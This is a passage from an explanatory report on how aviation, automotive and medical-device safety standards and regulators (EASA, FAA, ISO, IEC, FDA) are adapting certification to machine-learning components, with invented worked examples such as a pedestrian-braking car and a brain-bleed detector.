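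Step 2 is probably the hardest, because it has to make up for the missing detailed specification. For example, it may be unclear whether "daylight" includes a low sun shining straight into the lens. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the European regulator's guidance gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a model. It identifies a related difficulty in maintaining traceability from the conditions of use to the constituent's operational design domain, and from there to the network.

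### Learning assurance and the European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. In EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, this is all the planned work that justifies confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with disturbances and generalise to inputs it has not seen before.

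Under this definition, errors occur in the learning process. A mislabelled image or a type of weather missing from the data is an error that the developers have to find and correct. A wrong answer on one test image may not count as an error if the model's overall performance is good enough.

EASA also wants developers to quantify how well a model generalises. In the example, a score of 98.4% on 1,000 independent test images is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97.4% to 99.0%, so it does not show that the model meets the 98% requirement. The same score on 10,000 images narrows the range to 98.1% to 98.6%, which is enough to show that it does. Like the 3/n rule, the calculation holds only if the test images match what the camera records in use.

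The objectives come from a series of EASA concept papers. In the second issue, published in March 2024, EASA calls them a first usable set and not yet definitive guidance. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people as a team (Level 2). These levels describe the human role and are separate from the design assurance levels (DALs) A to E.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and include unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labels. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September.

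A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular fields. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 sets of rules that may need amending, from airworthiness to ground handling.

EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved at all during the operation.

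EASA is therefore developing its guidance before the standard that would help companies follow it is finished. The November proposal cites the draft of ED-324, which covers only supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA was mainly worried about whether ED-324 would be ready in time to support its rules, and the delays since then have justified that concern.

### What happens to DO-178C's objectives

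The table sorts DO-178C's main objectives by what would happen to them for a learned component. It follows Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of EASA's objectives and the draft standard. The sorting is a matter of interpretation, and the standard's final text could change some entries.

| DO-178C objective | Equivalent for a learned component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the work, control versions and assure quality | The same, with data sets and trained models under version control too | Kept |
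| Qualify tools when the developer relies on their unchecked output | The same for training tools | Kept |
| Requirements comply with and trace to system requirements | Requirements include performance targets and an operational design domain | Reinterpreted |
| Program complies with its requirements | Model reaches its targets on independent test data | Reinterpreted |
| Program copes with abnormal inputs | Model also copes with noise, small changes to inputs and adverse conditions | Reinterpreted |
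| Source code complies with the detailed design | The same for the code that runs the model, plus a check that the installed model matches the trained one | Kept, with an addition |
| Detailed requirements are accurate and traceable | Data meet their specification, and each model version traces to its data and training run | Replaced |
| Tests cover the code's structure | Data cover the operational design domain, and developers estimate how well the model generalises | Replaced for the model; kept for ordinary code |

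The replaced objectives are those that first apply at Level C, where earlier attempts to approve a network under DO-178C alone stalled. The replacements do not establish the same things as the originals. Structural coverage helps find code not described in any requirement, whereas its replacement, data coverage, finds conditions missing from the images.

Suppose the company took most of its pictures of aircraft with a camera that had a speck of dust on the lens, and most of its pictures of empty sky with a clean one. The network might learn to look for the speck. Even if the images covered every aircraft type and sun angle in the specification, the network would get an excellent score on test images from the same two cameras. The developers would discover the problem only if they tested with another camera or happened to suspect the dust. Once they knew what to look for, they could use the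 new scheme to trace the model back to the faulty data. That would help them repair the model but would do little to prevent the failure.

### "Either correct and qualified"

In the group's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A qualified model may still have open problem reports, records of known faults that remain at approval. They treat the hardware that runs the model, such as sensors and graphics processors, as subject to random failure. This is the traditional division between design faults and worn-out parts, and it supports the view that a learned component's failures are ordinary design faults.

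But the same slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The example warning system counts as correct if it detects 98% of aircraft, so it can miss one in 50 and still be correct. A ticket machine that rejected one valid ticket in 50 would have a fault, and its developers would have to correct or record it. The group still judges a system either correct or incorrect, as with conventional software, but "correct" now allows for errors that developers expect and cannot remove one by one. The expectation of such errors was the best argument for a new kind of failure.

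### The FAA's approach

The FAA has started with individual products and plans to develop general rules from the experience. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap keeps the existing approval process except where it is clearly inadequate. The roadmap separates "learned" systems, which are frozen, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use, and begins with frozen systems in minor roles.

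The cruising-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace was one of the first cases. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and procedure, along with test results. Collins and the FAA recorded their agreement in an issue paper, the FAA's usual tool for questions its rules do not yet cover. The FAA did not relax the requirements for the network, even though it was a small part of a larger product. EASA takes the same position, which limits how much a developer can gain by surrounding a network with conventional software.

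The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and has too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of that model and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the error expected in use, the confidence in that estimate, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

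This objection is surprising because the FAA accepts DO-178C, which also assesses software largely by how people developed it. DO-178C even states that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified like that of a hardware failure, yet the FAA now asks for an expected error. The FAA's position makes sense if a good development process is weaker evidence for a network than for code, because reviewers can also read the code.

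The FAA calls a model's output "intended behavior" when the input is inside the operational design domain and "unintended behavior" when the input is outside it. If the warning system misses an aircraft on a clear day, the miss counts as intended behavior and falls under the expected error, although most conventional software engineers would call it a failure.

Bezzecchi and colleagues want the two regulators to accept a single standard, and warn that separate approvals could make learned components too expensive to use. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a single standard, but duplicated approval would raise costs for any manufacturer.

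### The ceiling at DAL C

The August 2025 draft covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, and only up to DAL C or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. It also leaves out security and human factors. Security is omitted partly because aviation already has separate standards for it. But those standards were not written with adversarial examples in mind, and a report on the security of learned components was still a draft in October 2026.

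The group says it set the ceiling out of caution, to guard against "novelty uncertainties". EASA has its own version of the limit and plans to revisit it as methods improve. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the working group, which includes regulators, has been unable to agree on any guidance for Levels A and B. A committee that works by consensus may set a low limit only because its members cannot agree on a higher one.

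Aviation was less cautious about some earlier techniques. When DO-178C came out in 2011, its supplements for executable models, object-oriented programming and formal methods covered every level up to A. Engineers had years of experience with those techniques by then, which may explain the difference. But people could also read and review what those techniques produced, and more experience won't let them do the same with a network's weights.

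The ceiling does not keep learned components out of every role in which a failure could kill. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs DAL A in a large passenger aircraft, but EUROCAE notes that the same failure may require only DAL C in many small general aviation aircraft. On its face, the draft would allow a learned component in that role. The limit therefore concerns how rigorous the evidence must be, rather than whether lives may ever depend on a learned component.

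The amount of testing each level would need helps explain why the limit falls where it does. For large aircraft, the usual target for the failures behind DAL C is fewer than one per 100,000 flight hours, compared with one per 10 million for DAL B and one per billion for DAL A. By the 3/n rule, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could support the DAL C figure after one year without a failure, but would need 100 years for DAL B and 10,000 for DAL A.

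At DAL C, but not at DAL A, measured performance could therefore plausibly make up for the design reviews that a network's developers cannot offer. The group does not make this argument, and the targets apply to failures of a whole system, whatever their cause.

If inexperience is the only obstacle, service history should eventually allow a higher assurance level. A fleet ten times as large could support the DAL B figure within a decade if nobody retrained the model. A learned component could reach DAL A only with other evidence, such as a proof or an independent conventional backup. The group's plans for a second issue of the standard mention more learning techniques, including reinforcement learning, but no higher assurance level.

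## How the car and medical-device standards are being adapted

Before learned components became common, carmakers already had to deal with systems that behaved dangerously without malfunctioning. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. According to ISO, the draft of the standard's next edition keeps the statement that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well they work when every part functions as designed.

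On the curved motorway ramp described earlier, adaptive cruise control can be dangerous even though its radar and program both work as designed. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

Under ISO 21448, the weakness in the cruise control is a functional insufficiency. It may be in the specification, if nobody considered tight curves, or in performance, if the radar's view is too narrow. The curve is the triggering condition because it turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Engineers look for such conditions, then improve the function or restrict its use. They also test the car to find hazardous situations that nobody has listed. The manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

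Whether these failures involve a fault depends on the definition of "fault." Avižienis and colleagues would say that a specification that overlooks tight curves contains one. ISO 21448 treats such cases separately from malfunctions, but it applies to radars and hand-written programs as well as neural networks, so carmakers did not create the category to cover a new kind of failure in learned components.

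### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Its scope includes insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI, according to ISO (2024). Developers still have to meet ISO 26262 for the hardware errors and ordinary systematic faults. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for the model and its data.

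*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies that life cycle to a network that detects road signs. The stages are similar to those of AMLAS, a method Hawkins co-wrote. Developers first define the input space, including the driving conditions and the format of the camera images. They then turn a requirement for the car into requirements for the network and its data.

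| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Car | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Learned component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Score at least 0.90 on a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness |
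| Data | Include every viable combination of those conditions, with equal numbers of each type of sign |

These requirements partly replace the missing middle level of the specification, but they specify average performance. A network that completely missed one stop sign in 20 and detected the rest in every frame could meet the 95% target. Hawkins points out that the car has several chances to detect each sign, but that helps only if the misses are spread across different signs.

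The data requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. Hawkins lists six features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four settings. These make 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 cases across the 43 types of sign in the data set, which has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations may be impossible, but the developers would still have very few real images of many of the others. In the example, the developers find too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificially altered ones. They also have too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merge those signs into one class. This balances the data, but the network can no longer identify which animal a sign warns about.

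People who did not develop the model create the final test data, which includes extra images of difficult conditions. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model scores above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The developers must report limits like this to the team responsible for the whole car. This reporting connects ISO/PAS 8800 to the other two standards, because the car's engineers may be able to compensate for a weakness that the network's developers cannot remove.

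### A missed pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a company is developing a car that uses a camera and a neural network to brake for pedestrians at up to 60 km/h. The figures below are invented.

1. **Grade the hazard (ISO 26262).** Engineers consider what happens if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and assign an ASIL. They develop the brake controller, the camera's electronics and the program that runs the network accordingly.
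2. **Look for insufficiencies (ISO 21448).** They ask when a car with no defects might still miss someone, and identify dusk and dark clothing as triggering conditions. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h. They therefore require detection at 30 metres.
3. **Set requirements for the model and data (ISO/PAS 8800).** The network must meet its target at dusk as well as in daylight. The developers find that only 1% of their images show dusk and collect more. They also check the labels carefully, because people who label dark images can miss pedestrians too.
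4. **Train and test (ISO/PAS 8800).** The retrained network meets the target at dusk only for people within 20 metres. The developers report this limit.
5. **Change the car (ISO 21448).** A car that detects a person at 20 metres can stop in time from about 49 km/h. The engineers limit its speed at dusk to 45 km/h, then test the whole car for other conditions they have overlooked.

If the car later hits someone at dusk, the correction depends on what went wrong.

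| Cause | Main standard | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| A program discards detections when the headlights come on | ISO 26262 | Correct the program |
| The camera collects too little light to show the person | ISO 21448 | Add another sensor or reduce speed |
| The image shows the person, but the training data had too few people at dusk | ISO/PAS 8800 | Add data, retrain and test again |

A fourth possibility, which is harder to classify, is that the network detected hundreds of similar pedestrians but missed this one, and no one can find a gap in the data. If its overall miss rate is within the target, the developers may have met all their requirements. They can treat the miss as part of the error they already accepted, but the standards do not identify a cause they could correct.

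### The next edition of ISO 26262

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would come out in 2027 and listed AI among the subjects that edition needed to cover. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools. The ballot runs into January 2027, and the committee must then address any comments, so publication in 2027 looks possible, but the schedule is tight.

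The Part 8 draft keeps nominal performance out of scope, so carmakers will still need ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The draft also covers how to connect a system developed under ISO 26262 to one that was not.

### Objections to the car standards

One objection to ISO/PAS 8800 is that manufacturers set their own targets, so two companies could follow the same life cycle and accept very different miss rates. Neither the 95% nor the 0.90 in the stop-sign example comes from the standard. CARIAD similarly complains that it does not explain how an AI system should reach a given ASIL. However, a universal number would make little sense, because a slow delivery vehicle with three kinds of sensor can tolerate more camera errors than a fast car with only one. Since targets need to vary, someone outside the company needs to check how it chose them.

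The term "insufficiency" can also make an avoidable mistake look like a natural limit of the technology. Uber's software did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448 this would be an insufficiency in the specification, but engineers could have foreseen that people cross elsewhere. Still, the standard requires engineers to reduce the risk from a known hazardous situation, whatever they call its cause.

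The search for unknown situations is the weakest part. Manufacturers following ISO 21448 have to look for them, but the 3/n rule still limits what they can conclude if they find none.

### What IEC 62304 requires of a learned component

Much of IEC 62304 applies to a learned component without change. The manufacturer must plan the development, write requirements, control risks, track versions and investigate reported problems. The standard also has rules for "software of unknown provenance", which includes ready-made software not written for a medical device. A pretrained network from another company could reasonably fall under these rules. The manufacturer would then have to specify its requirements for the network and, in the higher safety classes, check any published list of known faults. Few networks come with a list of the images they get wrong, although code libraries often have lists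 of known faults.

When manufacturers choose a safety class for software, IEC 62304 also requires them to assume that the software will fail. Johner Institute, a German consultancy, complains that manufacturers often misread this rule, which applies only to choosing the class. The assumption is realistic for a learned component, because a program that misses 5% of bleeds in brain scans will eventually fail if a hospital keeps using it.

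The standard sets no requirements for the quality of training data. A manufacturer could follow its development process and still train the bleed detector almost entirely on scans of men. A good risk analysis should catch this, but the standard does not require the manufacturer to report results separately for women, older patients or any other group.

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to analyse problem reports for trends, which can reveal drift when users notice and report failures. But users of the bleed detector described earlier might report few failures even after a new scanner tripled its miss rate.

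These omissions are partly deliberate, because IEC (2006) left validation to other standards and the regulator's review, even for products made entirely of software.

### The revision of IEC 62304

A first attempt at a second edition of IEC 62304 stalled because the main parties could not agree, according to Jama Software's *[Webinar Recap] IEC 62304 Edition 2*, which reports a talk by Christian Kaestner, one of 73 experts on the current project. The new attempt produced its first committee draft in 2025, which drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 Johner Institute reported that the working group expected to issue a second committee draft within weeks. It did not expect the final draft until 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029. In late 2026 manufacturers are therefore still using the 2006 standard with its 2015 amendment.

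The draft would replace the three safety classes with two levels. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that Level I roughly replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C. The draft would also extend the standard from medical device software to health software in general, such as hospital record systems and fitness apps.

The new scope includes AI, but the draft wording in BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304* makes a large exception for data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" in AI software. A note describes training data as having their own life cycle and refers manufacturers to other standards. An early draft contained new requirements for planning AI development, but these appear to have become optional. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), citing the German electrotechnical association VDE, reports that the July 2026 working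 draft puts its AI material in an annex with no new mandatory requirements.

Johner Institute found that an earlier draft kept many old problems and missed the chance for larger improvements. For example, it criticized the requirement that manufacturers write a detailed design for each software unit. A unit is by definition a part they do not divide further, so it is unclear what the design should describe. The problem is worse for a neural network, because a reviewer could read a complete description of its layers and weights and still not know why it misses a bleed.

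The drafters reply that IEC 62304 describes a process and relies on other standards for product-specific requirements. According to Jama Software, giving AI a small role was deliberate. Kaestner also says the team wants to stay close to its agreed plan so that the project does not stall again. This is a reasonable way to finish a standard, provided the other standards fill the gaps.

In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a 32-page guide to applying the general standard for medical device risk management to machine learning. Its subjects include bias and the device's degree of autonomy (CEN, 2026). Because it is guidance, it does not set a maximum miss rate for any group of patients. A separate standard on testing, IEC 63450, is still a draft. It was open for comment in Germany from July to September 2026, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled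 Medical Devices* (2026).

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has focused more on changes that manufacturers make to devices after approval. Under its usual rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, even if the manufacturer's own tests go well. Retraining a model can easily be such a change. A company that retrained a model four times a year might need four submissions, so it might delay fixing a known weakness.

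With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

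Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance covers product labelling and the changes that still need a new submission. These include changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, generally, changes to the plan itself. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA expects to discuss revisions with manufacturers before it authorises a plan.

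Other countries may adopt the idea. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for such plans in August 2026.

### Retraining the bleed detector

The maker of the bleed detector could have prepared for new scanners with a plan like this invented one.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA authorises |
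|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on scans from new CT scanners, for the same purpose and the same kinds of patient |
| Method | Test each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, including 300 bleeds from each type of scanner |
| Pass mark | Miss no more than 15 of the 300 bleeds (5%) on any scanner, with no more false alarms than before |
| Effects | Retraining may make results worse on older scanners, so retest those too and keep the previous version ready to restore |

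In the earlier sample recall record, retraining raised the miss rate on the old scanner to 6%. At that rate the model would miss 18 of the 300 test bleeds, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer could retrain with more scans from the old scanner and, if the next version passed on both scanners, release it without a new submission.

The manufacturer would need a new submission to make the program detect strokes that do not involve bleeding, because that is a new purpose. It would probably also need one to extend a product for adults to young children. It could not raise the limit from 15 misses to 18 to pass a version that had narrowly failed.

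A plan like this relies on its test to reject bad versions, but a model with a true miss rate of 7% would still have about a one in ten chance of passing with 300 cases. If the manufacturer tried ten such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be about two in three. Reliably distinguishing a 6% miss rate from 5% would take roughly 3,000 bleeds for each scanner, and the hospital in the example sees only 100 a year. The manufacturer could learn more from the same scans by running the old and new versions on all of them and examining every bleed that only the new version misses. A good plan would also limit the number of attempts or require new test scans after each failure.

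A broader objection is that the FDA approves a procedure before the retrained model exists, so doctors may use the model without anyone outside the company having checked its results. But if the FDA had to review each retrained model, the old one would continue to miss 15% of bleeds on the new scanner while the manufacturer prepared a submission and waited for a decision. A plan with a separate pass mark for each scanner also makes the manufacturer define success before it sees the results, which few of the recall records show anyone doing.

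### The draft guidance of January 2025

In January 2025 the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering their whole life cycle and what manufacturers should put in a marketing application. It addresses the three subjects missing from IEC 62304. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from and how well the data represent the intended patients, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor the device in use.

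The draft was not final in early October 2026. The FDA had earlier listed finishing it among its lower priorities, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that this is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, along with a first draft on generative AI. Even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

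The FDA has therefore finalized its guidance on changing a model before its guidance on showing that the original model works. Reviewers can still ask for evidence about data and patient groups in an individual application. But a change plan usually compares a new version with the current one. If the first model was never tested properly on older women, requiring later versions to be no worse does little to protect those women.

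### Why the two sectors started in different places

The law explains part of the difference. The FDA authorises many devices before sale, so any significant change may require another review. The US road-safety regulator does not approve car models in advance. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and recall them if a safety defect appears. Waymo could therefore update its whole fleet after the school-bus incidents without first getting the regulator's approval.

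Medicine also had less need for a separate category of failure without a fault. Doctors have long used tests with known rates of missed disease and false alarms, and they don't usually call a test defective because it misses one patient in 20. Car safety engineers worked mainly with parts that were supposed to work every time, such as brakes and airbags, so they needed a new way to describe a sensor that works as designed and still fails to detect someone.

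Each sector could use the other's method. A medical-device manufacturer could treat a new scanner as a triggering condition, look for similar conditions before release and tell hospitals which conditions the model handles badly. A carmaker could commit in advance to the tests a retrained model must pass, including tests of behaviour the retraining was not meant to affect.

Such a commitment might have helped Waymo find its school-bus fault before release, but only if the tests had included a stopped school bus.
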